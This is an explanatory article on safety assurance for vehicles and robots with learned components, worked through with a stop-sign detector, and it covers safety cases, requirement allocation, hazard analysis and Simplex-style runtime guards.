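# Assuring cyber-physical systems that contain learned components: safety cases, runtime monitoring and lifecycle controls

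## What has to be assured when a physical system contains a learned component

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on the physical world in a closed loop. Examples include cars with automatic braking, aircraft autopilots, warehouse robots and insulin pumps. Many such systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A typical job for a learned component is recognising objects in camera images. Another is interpreting sonar data. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven case studies, including an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables and uses neural networks to interpret its sonar data.

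Assurance means producing good grounds for confidence that a system has some property, in this case safety. Standards for road vehicles define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so a safe system can still have accidents. Somebody has to decide how much risk is reasonable and then show that the system stays below that level. When the system contains a learned component, this takes safety engineering, statistics, control of data, security work and monitoring in use, often done by separate teams under separate standards.

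The running example is a camera-based stop-sign detector. Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, worked through its design for the British Standards Institution in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025).

### From the camera to the brakes

In Hawkins's design, a video camera feeds a pre-processing step, which evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame. This step can also reject frames that are too dark or noisy. The learned component then draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, for example as a "stop sign". The results go into an object database, which combines them with information from other channels, follows each object over time and estimates where it is. Decision software uses the database to select an action, control electronics apply the brakes, and the car slows. Because the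 car has moved, the next frame shows a slightly different scene, and the loop starts again.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe this as a sense-plan-act loop and note that designers often use learning for sensing and more traditional software for planning. Some designs instead train one network for the whole path from images to driving, which leaves engineers fewer intermediate points to check.

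A small error early in the loop can have a large physical effect at the end of it. A car approaching a stop line at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) needs about 39 metres to stop if its software takes half a second to confirm a sign and start braking, and the car then brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s². If the detector first reports the sign at 48 metres, the car can stop with room to spare. If glare hides the sign for two more seconds, the detector still recognises it, but only at about 20 metres, and the car crosses the line at about 38 km/h. Braking twice as hard only reduces that speed to about 21 km/h.

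A false detection can also cause harm by making the car stop for no reason, with traffic close behind. Misjudging a sign's position can be just as bad. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway, which could bring a car to an abrupt halt on the main carriageway. It also lists confusions between labels, such as reading a 30 mph limit as 60.

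### What conventional assurance relies on

An engineer can write down what the software that turns a brake request into hydraulic pressure must do for every input. A reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and a tester can repeat a test and get the same result. Rueß and Burton add that assurance also relies on some less visible conditions: a responsible human to fall back on, a well-defined setting, and a complete specification before operation starts.

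A trained model lacks the first of these supports, the detailed written requirement. "Detect stop signs in time" is a good requirement, but nobody can refine it into rules about pixels, which is why people use learning for the task. Paterson and colleagues describe representative data sets as taking the place of the detailed specification. As a result, some assumptions go unstated. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that a model's assumptions are implicit in its architecture and training data, and that assumptions about where it may be used are implicit in the test data. If no training image shows a low sun, for example, the model depends on an assumption about the sun that no document records.

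A learned component also lacks most of the traceability of conventional code. Reviewers can inspect the program that trains the model because it is ordinary code, but the trained model is a large set of numerical weights, with no line that handles a particular condition such as glare.

A trained network usually gives the same output for the same image, so tests of it are repeatable, but a passed test implies little about how the network will handle other images. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Really Different with AI* that these models are highly nonlinear, so a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal. Passing on one photograph of a sign is therefore weak evidence about a nearly identical photograph. Test results also do not carry over to the next version of the network. Fine-tuning, meaning further training for a specific task, changes the weights,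 and Ullrich and colleagues conclude that this makes earlier validation obsolete.

Some of the difficulty would exist without learning. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional development process in which each level of requirements has a matching level of tests. Nolte and colleagues reply that much of the problem comes from the open world, because developers of a car for public roads cannot foresee every situation, whatever technology they use. If a road worker holds up a stop sign, or a van has a picture of one on its back doors, somebody has to decide what the car should do, whether its software is learned or hand-written. Wrong labels, thin coverage in the training data and sensitivity to tiny input changes do come with learning. The distinction matters in practice because more training data will not make up for a missing decision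 about road workers.

### Four kinds of failure

All of the following produce the same symptom, a stop sign that the detector does not report.

A **random hardware fault** occurs at an unpredictable time because a physical part has degraded, for example when a memory chip that holds the model's weights starts to fail. Engineers estimate how often such faults occur and add checks or spare parts. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, found the standard definition incomplete and gave the example of a few stray photons that change a bit in memory.

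A **systematic fault** comes from a human mistake. For example, if a programmer swaps the red and blue colour channels in pre-processing, every red sign reaches the detector as blue. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Failures and Failure Classification* that such a mistake can enter in any phase of a system's life, and that the failure should in theory never return once the mistake is properly corrected.

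A **functional insufficiency** is a shortfall in what a component can do even though nothing in it has broken. For example, a detector may miss a sign in low sun although the chip works and the code does what its author intended. The boundary with systematic faults is blurry, since one could call the lack of low-sun training images a mistake. However, swapping the colour channels back completely removes that systematic fault, whereas retraining on low-sun images usually only makes misses rarer and may make the detector worse at something else.

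An **attack** is a failure that somebody causes on purpose. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security describes two kinds, using traffic signs as the example. In one, an attacker adds a perturbation that makes a model classify a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit. In the other, the attacker poisons the training data. Failure rates from ordinary driving are of little use for assessing attacks, because an attacker can choose when and where to strike.

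Three road vehicle standards from ISO, the international standards body, cover different parts of what has to be assured. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and expressly excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components.

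### Five disciplines and one missed sign

A car drives west towards a junction with the sun low over the road. Its detector fails to detect the stop sign, and the car crosses the line without stopping. Five groups of specialists might investigate, and each would write a different report.

| Discipline | Question | The missed sign, in its terms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | What harm can the system cause, and what must each part do to prevent it? | The car entered a junction without stopping, and no other part of the design made up for the miss. |
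| Reliability analysis | How often does this failure happen in real use, and how sure are we? | The detector failed on one demand. The rate depends on how often drivers pass stop signs in low sun. |
| Data and model control | Exactly which data, code and settings produced this model, and does the evidence apply to it? | This version had few low-sun images in training, or a recent update changed its behaviour in glare. |
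| Cybersecurity | Who could make this happen on purpose, and how? | There is no sign of tampering so far, but someone with a bright lamp might reproduce the effect. |
| Runtime monitoring | Are the component, its inputs and its assumptions acceptable at this moment? | Glare had washed out the image, and the alarm came late or never. |

All of these reports are correct, but none would be enough to prevent the next miss. A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and needs human supervision, shows how hard these questions are to separate in practice. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla had a monitor for degraded camera images. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed,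 the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company also described limits in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

So an apparent monitoring problem was also a data-control problem, which weakened any estimate of frequency. In its follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks about all of these issues and requests monthly mileage in each driving mode, the software version in each crash, the visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise, and the time from when an obstruction first appears to when the driver is alerted. The investigation was still open when NHTSA sent the letter in July 2026, so the defect remained an allegation.

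Some of this work benefits from cooperation. Whoever sets the alarm threshold has to learn from the safety engineers how many seconds of warning are useful, and a failure rate means little until someone says which version of the model it describes. Separation is also useful. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team create the data for the final verification. A team that forgot about low sun when collecting training images would probably forget it again when collecting test images.

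### Why an accurate model can be part of an unsafe system

Suppose a test shows that the detector recognises 99.5% of stop signs in time, and that 2% of the signs in the test were in low sun. If all the misses fall within that 2%, the detector misses a quarter of the signs in low sun (0.5 divided by 2). A driver who passes five stop signs in low sun every evening can then expect more than one miss per evening on average. Drivers can therefore learn little from an average over a test set unless the test has the same mix of situations as their own roads. Engineers call that mix the operational profile.

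Even a correct average for the right mix of situations would describe only the detector. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that information about uncertainty can get lost or change at every boundary between sensor and action, so a strong benchmark score does not show that the whole system behaves correctly. For instance, a low-confidence detection may enter the object database as a certain one. Conversely, a mediocre detector may be adequate in a car that also has a reliable map of stop signs and slows down whenever the camera's detections don't match the map. Paterson and colleagues conclude more generally that claims about the safety of a learned component make sense only relative to a particular system, its environment and its hazards.

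### The safety case, the operational design domain and the contract

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its top-level claim might be that a car handles stop-controlled junctions with acceptable risk. Engineers break this claim into narrower ones about the detector, the brakes and the monitor, until a test result or an analysis can support each one directly. The argument must also state its assumptions, since it holds only where they do. Safety cases are well established in nuclear energy and air-traffic control, and are now reaching automated cars. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, described the safety case as the organising mechanism in what was then a draft UN regulation. By June, UN News (2026) was reporting that manufacturers must demonstrate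 that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring them on the road.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) mentions restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of particular road features. Hawkins's list for the sign detector includes rain, fog, ambient light, the angle of glare, and damage to the sign or objects in front of it. If the ODD excludes low sun, the detector no longer has to work in that glare, but the sun can still come out from behind a building in the middle of a journey. The monitor then has to recognise that the car has left its ODD, and the car has to respond safely.

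An assume-guarantee contract does something similar for a single component. It states what the component must do and under what conditions. The detector's contract might require it to report stop signs within a set distance with a set probability, assuming a clean lens, an image without heavy glare and a speed below some limit. Zheng and colleagues want such contracts to cover bad conditions too, so that a component outputs "unknown" when its assumptions fail rather than passing on a guess. They add that writing a contract guarantees nothing by itself, and engineers still need evidence that the detector meets it. The contract's immediate use is to show the designers of the rest of the car what they may rely on and when they need a fallback.

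## Deriving safety requirements for the learned component

The detector's contract still has blanks in it. How far away must it report a stop sign, how reliably, and in what light? Engineers fill in these blanks by working down from the harm that the whole car could cause:

1. Define the ODD, because a detector for dry daylight roads has an easier job than one for winter nights.
2. Identify the hazards, meaning behaviours of the car that could hurt someone, such as entering a junction without stopping.
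3. Set a tolerable rate of harm for the whole system.
4. Allocate a share of that rate to each hazard, and then to the learned component, allowing for whatever else might prevent the accident.
5. State the component's share as something a tester can measure.

Few projects go straight down this list. A poor test result at the last step often sends the team back to the ODD.

### Finding the hazards

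Many hazard analyses focus on failures. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list what each part does, ask how each function could go wrong, and rank the possible failures. Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers can readily use these methods to identify a blocked lens, corrupted weights, a missed sign or a wrong label in the sign detector, and to connect each one to its effect on the car.

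System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, look for unsafe control actions, and then ask what could lead to each one. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, according to the summary of the method in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). For the command to brake at a stop line, they might look like this:

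| The braking command is unsafe because | Possible scenario |
|---|---|
| it never comes | The detector finds the sign, but the object database drops it. |
| it comes when it should not | The car brakes on a motorway for a sign on the exit road. |
| it comes too early, too late or out of order | Glare delays the first detection until the car is 20 metres away. |
| it ends too soon or lasts too long | The sign leaves the camera's view as the car gets close, and the car releases its brakes. |

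The dropped sign is a realistic case because, as Hawkins notes, the database's finite capacity forces its software to merge and discard objects. The detector could find the sign in every frame, the database could follow its discarding rule exactly, and the car would still run the sign. An FMEA of the detector alone would not find this problem. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), which applied STPA to an automated vehicle project at the supplier Continental, argues that FTA and FMEA are inadequate for such interactions. A company can still use all three methods, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists them among those the robotaxi company uses.

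STPA does not deal with likelihood, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) points out, so it cannot supply the numbers for the later steps. It can also treat a neural network as a single box. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, a variant that also covers the development process and the finer functions inside the learned part. In the paper's comparison, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. For controllers that learn by trial and error, *RL-STPA* (2026) looks for loss scenarios by experimenting on the trained controller rather than studying the diagram.

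An analysis restricted to malfunctions can also end before it finds a serious hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hands-off driving feature meant only for motorways. An analysis under ISO 26262 rated unintended activation "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough, on the grounds that the driver remains responsible. An analysis under ISO 21448 then considered a car on a smaller road beside a motorway. The perception software places the car on the motorway and offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane. Severe injuries are possible even though nothing has malfunctioned. The example is constructed, but it shows why a QM rating should not exempt a learned component from further analysis.

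### Setting a tolerable rate and sharing it out

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the process behind BMW's first eyes-off driving system, which works in motorway traffic jams. They require the system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do in the same conditions, with an added safety margin. Their illustrative figures for manual driving are 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours, which gives a ceiling of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour before the margin is applied.

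Each hazard then gets part of this budget. For a hazard that arises on separate occasions, such as a junction, Werling and colleagues multiply four factors:

injury rate = rate of the situation × chance of the wrong behaviour × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

Suppose the safety team allows missed stop signs to cause at most 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour. The car meets 10 stop signs an hour, one failure to stop in 100 leads to a collision, and one collision in 10 causes a severe injury. The car may therefore fail to stop at no more than one sign in a million (10⁻⁸ divided by 10 × 0.01 × 0.1). If a map catches 99 of every 100 signs that the camera's detector misses, the detector may miss up to one sign in 10,000.

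The map has made the detector's task 100 times easier, so this assumption needs as much evidence as the detector does. A temporary sign at roadworks will be missing from the map and may also look unusual to the detector. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that neglecting such dependencies may undermine the whole breakdown. The four factors can also share causes. For example, darkness may make a miss more likely and give crossing drivers less time to react. In such cases, Werling and colleagues recommend either using cautious estimates or splitting the situation into narrower ones.

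### The requirements in the BSI use case

Hawkins uses the same method but sets the limit by distance. A safety analysis determines how many missed stop signs are permissible per 1,000 miles, and engineers convert this into a probability of missing any single sign, using the number of signs a car is expected to encounter over that distance. The use case gives neither the permissible number of misses nor the expected number of signs. In the example above, a car that averages 20 mph would encounter 500 signs in 1,000 miles, so the limit would be 0.05 missed signs per 1,000 miles, or one in 20,000 miles.

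Hawkins then turns to individual frames. How many detections the car needs depends on the frame rate and the decision software, and the distance depends on the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road. He arrives at three requirements:

- **Missed signs:** the component must detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
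- **False detections:** where there is no stop sign, the component must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **Position:** the system must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Under the assumptions of the earlier braking example, a car travelling at up to about 74 km/h can stop within 80 metres. If a slippery road allows braking at only 2 m/s², the limit falls to about 61 km/h. The use case does not specify a top speed, so readers cannot tell whether 80 metres is enough. There is also no calculation deriving the figure of 95% of frames from the number of misses per 1,000 miles.

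The limit on false detections is ambiguous. Read literally, it allows a false detection in 98% of frames. It probably means that at least 99% of frames without a sign must be free of false detections, but it could also refer to detections in which the model has more than 99% confidence. Even under the probable reading, a model processing 10 frames a second could make a false detection every 10 seconds on average, so whether the limit is safe depends on how the rest of the car filters false detections.

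For training and testing the model, Hawkins replaces all three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This benchmark score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. He says engineers must still justify the threshold against the original requirements and relate the overlap between boxes to metres on the road. The threshold is hard to justify because fewer false detections can offset missed signs, leaving the score unchanged. It would be safer to keep the three requirements as separate pass marks and use the combined score only to compare candidate models.

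### From frames to signs

Suppose the decision software confirms a sign once it has three detections in five successive frames, and the detector finds the sign in 95% of frames. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of three or more misses in a five-frame window, and so of failing to confirm the sign, is about 0.12%. If the detector instead sees a given sign in all frames or in none, the window fails 5% of the time. Both detectors meet a requirement to find the sign in 95% of frames, but if the system is allowed to miss one sign in 10,000, the first failure rate is about 12 times that limit and the second is 500 times.

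Using more frames widens the gap between the estimates for independent and persistent errors. At 50 km/h and 10 frames a second, the car receives about 29 frames between 80 metres and 39 metres, the stopping distance in the earlier example, which is enough for five separate windows. If errors were independent, all five windows would fail in about 2 in 10¹⁵ approaches, which is not credible. If misses persist, the car still misses 5% of signs.

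Missed detections often persist across frames because some causes, such as a faded sign, last for the whole approach, while others, such as raindrops, change from frame to frame. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as a black car that absorbs a laser scanner's pulses. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect on collisions than the overall detection rate. A car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

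*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the assumption of independence to derive requirements for a camera system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The pilots also look for signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a faulty warning as minor and allows a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai uses a fault tree and the expected number of signs to convert this into a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation for the learned component. The system has 12 images in which to find a sign and must detect it in at least six. Assuming that misses in different images are independent, Pai calculates that the detector may miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images, and sets the limit at 10%.

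Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the calculation only sets the requirements and that testers must not use it to show that the system meets them. This works because he also keeps the requirement for the whole component, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, and wants testers to check it on realistic image sequences. The per-image limit alone would allow a detector that misses the same 10% of signs in every image, which is 500 times the sign-level limit.

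Another approach is to write a requirement that limits dangerous patterns of errors directly. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, start from a tolerable crash rate and identify which sequences of perception errors, in which driving situations, would cause a crash. They then limit how often those situations and sequences may occur. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies their method to a stopped car ahead. The tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. For the stop sign, the requirement would limit how often a run of misses leaves the sign unconfirmed at 39 metres.

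Such a pattern also corrects a less obvious flaw in counting frames. A car that brakes comfortably from 50 km/h spends about eight seconds within 80 metres of the sign, but only the first three seconds come before the 39-metre point. A detector that finds the sign in every frame after that point could therefore find it in only 86% of the earlier frames, which are the ones that matter, and still reach 95% overall.

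### Finding triggering conditions and reporting them

A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun, that turns a functional insufficiency into a hazardous behaviour. The search usually starts with a list of suspected conditions from people who know the sensor and the software. Werling and colleagues take the range of each suspected factor from the ODD, run planned experiments on a test track, and record the raw sensor data to replay through later software versions. They then use regression to separate the effects of the factors and decide which ones matter.

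The experiments have to vary several factors together, because the effect of one can depend on another. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on how far away a sensor detects a car that partly blocks the lane. In the formula that generated the data, the blocking car's angle matters only at high speed. A set of 100 runs that changed one factor at a time varied the angle only at low speed, so the angle appeared to make no difference. A design that covered all 16 combinations of four factors revealed its effect in only 96 runs. Similarly, low sun and a dirty windscreen might each be harmless to the sign detector but together stop it from detecting signs.

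Retraining may not remove a weakness found this way. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires the team to tell the designers of the surrounding system if the component does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only for some inputs. In Hawkins's use case, the report includes the environmental conditions that trigger each known weakness. "Misses rise sharply when the sun is within 10 degrees of the sign" is more useful to a designer than "recall is 97%". The designer can exclude those conditions from the ODD, lower the car's speed in them, add another source of information or ask for a monitor. Each changes the allocation, so the team has to redo the arithmetic.

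### Who breaks down the vehicle-level target?

ISO/PAS 8800 explains how to refine safety requirements already assigned to the AI component. Werling and colleagues object that it assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle-level target into error rates for that component. They say ISO 21448 calls for this breakdown but is vague about how to do it. The gap matters less for driver assistance, because a human can correct most failures and the remaining target may be modest enough to test on the road. In eyes-off driving, the human's ability to correct failures is limited.

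Hawkins's use case supports the objection because it starts from a permissible number of misses that an earlier analysis is supposed to have produced.

Werling and colleagues propose giving each hazardous situation its own risk budget and designing redundancy to meet it. In their example, a stopped car partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. If the automated car did not react, it would always collide, and one collision in 10 would be fatal. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail in only one encounter in two million. Testing one sensor to that level would take about two million encounters without a failure, so their design uses camera, radar and laser channels and brakes when two of the three agree.

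They then describe each channel's shortcomings with "safety performance variables", such as the distance at which a channel first locates the obstacle accurately enough. They prefer a distance to a pass or fail because a late detection can still make the crash less severe. Finally, they simulate the situation many times, drawing these variables and the road conditions from measured distributions, and compare the resulting injuries with the budget. In the example, the design exceeded its budget, mainly because of high speeds. They fixed this by limiting how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes, without changing the sensors.

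This fills the gap in the standards, but it requires data from a large fleet, track tests for rare situations and a good model of which failures occur together. Werling and colleagues note that radar and laser scanners can both struggle to pick out stationary objects. Their published numbers are illustrative, so outsiders can check the method but not BMW's result. A stop-sign detector with a single camera would gain less, because it could be compared only with a map.

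### Signs of a poor requirement

The most dangerous fault in a requirement is using an average that hides poor performance in a subgroup, as with the detector that recognised 99.5% of signs but missed a quarter of those in low sun. Hawkins asks for a score of 0.90 "over" a table of conditions, with three or four levels each for rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. The table has 1,728 combinations, and it is unclear from the wording whether each one must reach 0.90 or only the average.

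Abbaspour and colleagues address this problem in their requirements for software that checks whether a car is inside its ODD. They allow accuracy to differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between dry and wet roads. Limiting the difference is a good idea, but this limit is weak when errors are rare. Accuracy of 99.5% in one area and 97.5% in another would pass, although the second area has five times the error rate. A maximum error rate for each subgroup would be stricter and easier to understand.

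Another warning sign is a percentage given without saying how often the component produces a result. The same software must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in 10 hours. If it classifies five times a second, it produces 180,000 results in 10 hours, and 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors. A team that tested only the percentage could accept software that makes more than a thousand times as many errors as the second requirement allows.

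A better requirement for the stop-sign detector would specify the situation, the deadline and the unit of failure. For example, on approaches at up to 50 km/h within the ODD, the detector and its confirmation rule shall report a stop sign on the planned path, within 1.2 metres of its true position, before the car is 39 metres from the line. They may fail on at most one approach in 10,000 overall, and on at most one in 1,000 in low sun. If 2% of signs are in low sun, failures in that condition can account for at most a fifth of the total allowance.

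## Choosing the architecture and the fallback

If the detector cannot meet its limit of one failed approach in 10,000, or nobody can show that it does, the team can change the design around it. The architecture determines which parts of the car can command the brakes, which can overrule those commands, and what the car does when the learned component can no longer be trusted.

### Four architectures and the evidence they need

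ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI. Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, meaning a function that brings about or keeps a safe state when a particular hazard threatens. They can let AI control the equipment and have a non-AI safety function protect people from it. Or they can use AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The first two uses help to sort the main choices for a car:

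| Architecture | Use of AI | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The learned component performs the safety function itself. | Inside the safety function | The component meets the whole target throughout the ODD. |
| A conventional safety function guards the learned component. | Outside the safety function | The guard acts in time, its fallback works, and the learned component cannot interfere with either. |
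| Diverse channels vote. | Inside, with redundancy | Each channel is good enough, and the channels rarely fail together. |
| A human takes over. | Inside or outside, with a non-technical measure added | The person is watching, gets enough warning and responds correctly. |

The guard is attractive because much of the evidence then concerns simple software that engineers can analyse. However, a guard can only prevent harm that it can detect. A guard with a laser scanner can brake for a crossing lorry without classifying it, but it can't identify a stop sign from distance measurements. To guard against missed signs, the car needs a map of stop lines or a second detector, which would probably also be learned. A stop-sign detector is therefore likely to remain part of the safety function, even in a car with an excellent collision guard.

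ISO/IEC also grade each application by how much the AI can affect safety. At level A the AI runs inside the safety-related system, and at level B engineers use it only during development. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that still affects it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety function has to act. Level D is for AI that is separated well enough from the safety function to have no effect on it.

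Level C may be more accurate than level D for a learned planner that runs on its own isolated computer, because the rate at which dangerous commands get through depends on the planner as well as the guard. Suppose the planner gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the guard fails to correct one such command in 10,000. A dangerous command then gets through once in a million hours. If a retrained planner gives dangerous commands once an hour, one gets through every 10,000 hours, even though the guard is unchanged. The safety team therefore needs to know how often the planner gives commands that the guard must correct, and to check again after every update.

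### How the Simplex architecture works

A popular design for such a guard is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to try out new controllers safely on critical systems. It is a form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor can restrict or replace an untrusted component before harm occurs. The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system, and a runtime monitor applies the rule for switching to a simpler fallback controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) repeats a comparison with a driving instructor's dual-control car, where the student may drive for as long as the instructor can still step in.

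In a typical version, the following happens in every control cycle, often many times a second:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the system after one cycle of that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.
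5. The high-performance controller regains control once the system is well clear of danger, which stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the check in steps 2 and 3 and notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the high-performance controller. If a faulty sensor reports that the car is travelling at half its real speed, the monitor and the fallback controller will both use the wrong speed.

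The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still recover. For a car approaching an obstacle, these states are combinations of speed and distance. Engineers can rarely calculate the region's exact boundary, so they use a smaller region that they can show lies inside it. If they make this smaller region too small, the monitor switches too early. Musau and colleagues point out that always using the fallback controller would be safe, but the system might never do its job. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) found that its robot stayed within the safety limit but had a lower average speed, and that a dwell time of 12.45 seconds kept it in fallback mode for long periods.

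### A braking guard in numbers

Consider a guard that has a single fallback, hard braking in a straight line. If the car travels at speed *v*, braking starts after a delay *t*, and the car then slows at a constant rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 7.5 metres during the delay and 18.75 metres while braking, or 26.25 metres in total. The recoverable region at that speed is every distance above 26.25 metres.

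Another 0.3 seconds of delay adds 4.5 metres to the stopping distance. If the team sets the guard for a delay of 0.5 seconds and the real delay is 0.8, the car reaches the obstacle at about 26 km/h. The delay has to include every step from the sensor's measurement to when the brakes start to slow the car, and different teams are often responsible for different steps. A perception team that improves its detector by averaging over three more frames may use up the guard's margin without knowing it.

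The monitor must also account for the effect of the next command. Suppose it runs ten times a second and the high-performance controller requests an acceleration of 3 m/s². After one cycle the car will be closer to the obstacle and moving slightly faster, so the monitor can allow the command only if the obstacle is at least 28.7 metres away.

A comfortable stop from the same speed at 3 m/s² takes 45 metres, so the learned controller has 18.75 metres, or 1.25 seconds, to start braking before the guard intervenes. If the team assumes a slippery road and sets the guard for 3 m/s² at all times, this window disappears, and the guard may intervene during normal stops. An estimate of the road's grip would preserve the window on dry days, but the safety argument would then depend on that estimate.

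### Predicting every possible future

The braking formula works because the car has only one path to consider. When the car can steer among moving vehicles and its sensors are slightly wrong, each command could lead to many different states. Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains all of them, provided the errors stay within stated limits.

Musau and colleagues did this in real time on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their monitor calculates the set of positions that the car could reach over a short period. If this set touches a wall, an obstacle or the corresponding set for another car, a safety controller takes over. The method does not depend on how the high-performance controller works, so the researchers could use it with several kinds, including learned ones. Their model of the surroundings assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction during the period, so a sudden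 swerve could invalidate the prediction.

Real-time reachability is also computationally demanding. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that the calculated sets tend to overestimate the true ones more with each step, causing unnecessary interventions. If the calculation misses its deadline, the monitor has no valid result. Their method instead calculates recoverable regions in advance for paths of different curvature and looks up the relevant ones while the vehicle is driving. It also allows several fallback controllers, because each can recover from some states that the others cannot.

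Their tests show that a guarantee proved for a model can fail by a wide margin on a real machine. A delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while the researchers reversed its steering commands. In 4,000 simulated runs using the same equations as the proof, predicting one 0.05-second cycle ahead kept the robot within 0.982 metres of its path. Under the same rule, the real robot strayed by 5 to 11 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and delays in the motors. Predicting ten cycles ahead mostly worked, but the robot still broke the limit three times when it could switch between two fallback controllers. With 15 cycles, it stayed within 0.69 metres in every test.

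The longer prediction is a safety margin that the researchers found by experiment, so it should hold only for similar robots, speeds and surfaces. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average, which suggests that computing power need not be the obstacle when engineers do the hard calculations beforehand.

### Switching controllers or filtering commands

Switching removes the high-performance controller from the loop, whereas a safety filter keeps it in the loop and changes individual commands, ideally by as little as possible. If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s² but the car can safely accelerate at no more than 1 m/s², the filter reduces the command to 1 m/s².

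Filtering interrupts the journey less, but Jäger and colleagues describe two weaknesses. Near the edge of the safe region, the filter can turn on and off rapidly, which makes the movement jerky and wears out the machinery. It may also fail to find an acceptable command in time, or at all. They also consider blending, which gradually shifts weight from one controller's command to the other's. Blending is smoother, but two sensible commands can cancel out, as when one controller steers left around an obstacle, the other steers right, and the average of the two goes straight into it.

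Zheng and colleagues propose combining the two main methods by filtering isolated bad commands and switching to the fallback when the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold. This division suits the stop-sign car. Limiting acceleration works well when the planner accelerates slightly too hard, but it won't help much when glare has washed out the camera image, because the next command will depend on an equally bad image.

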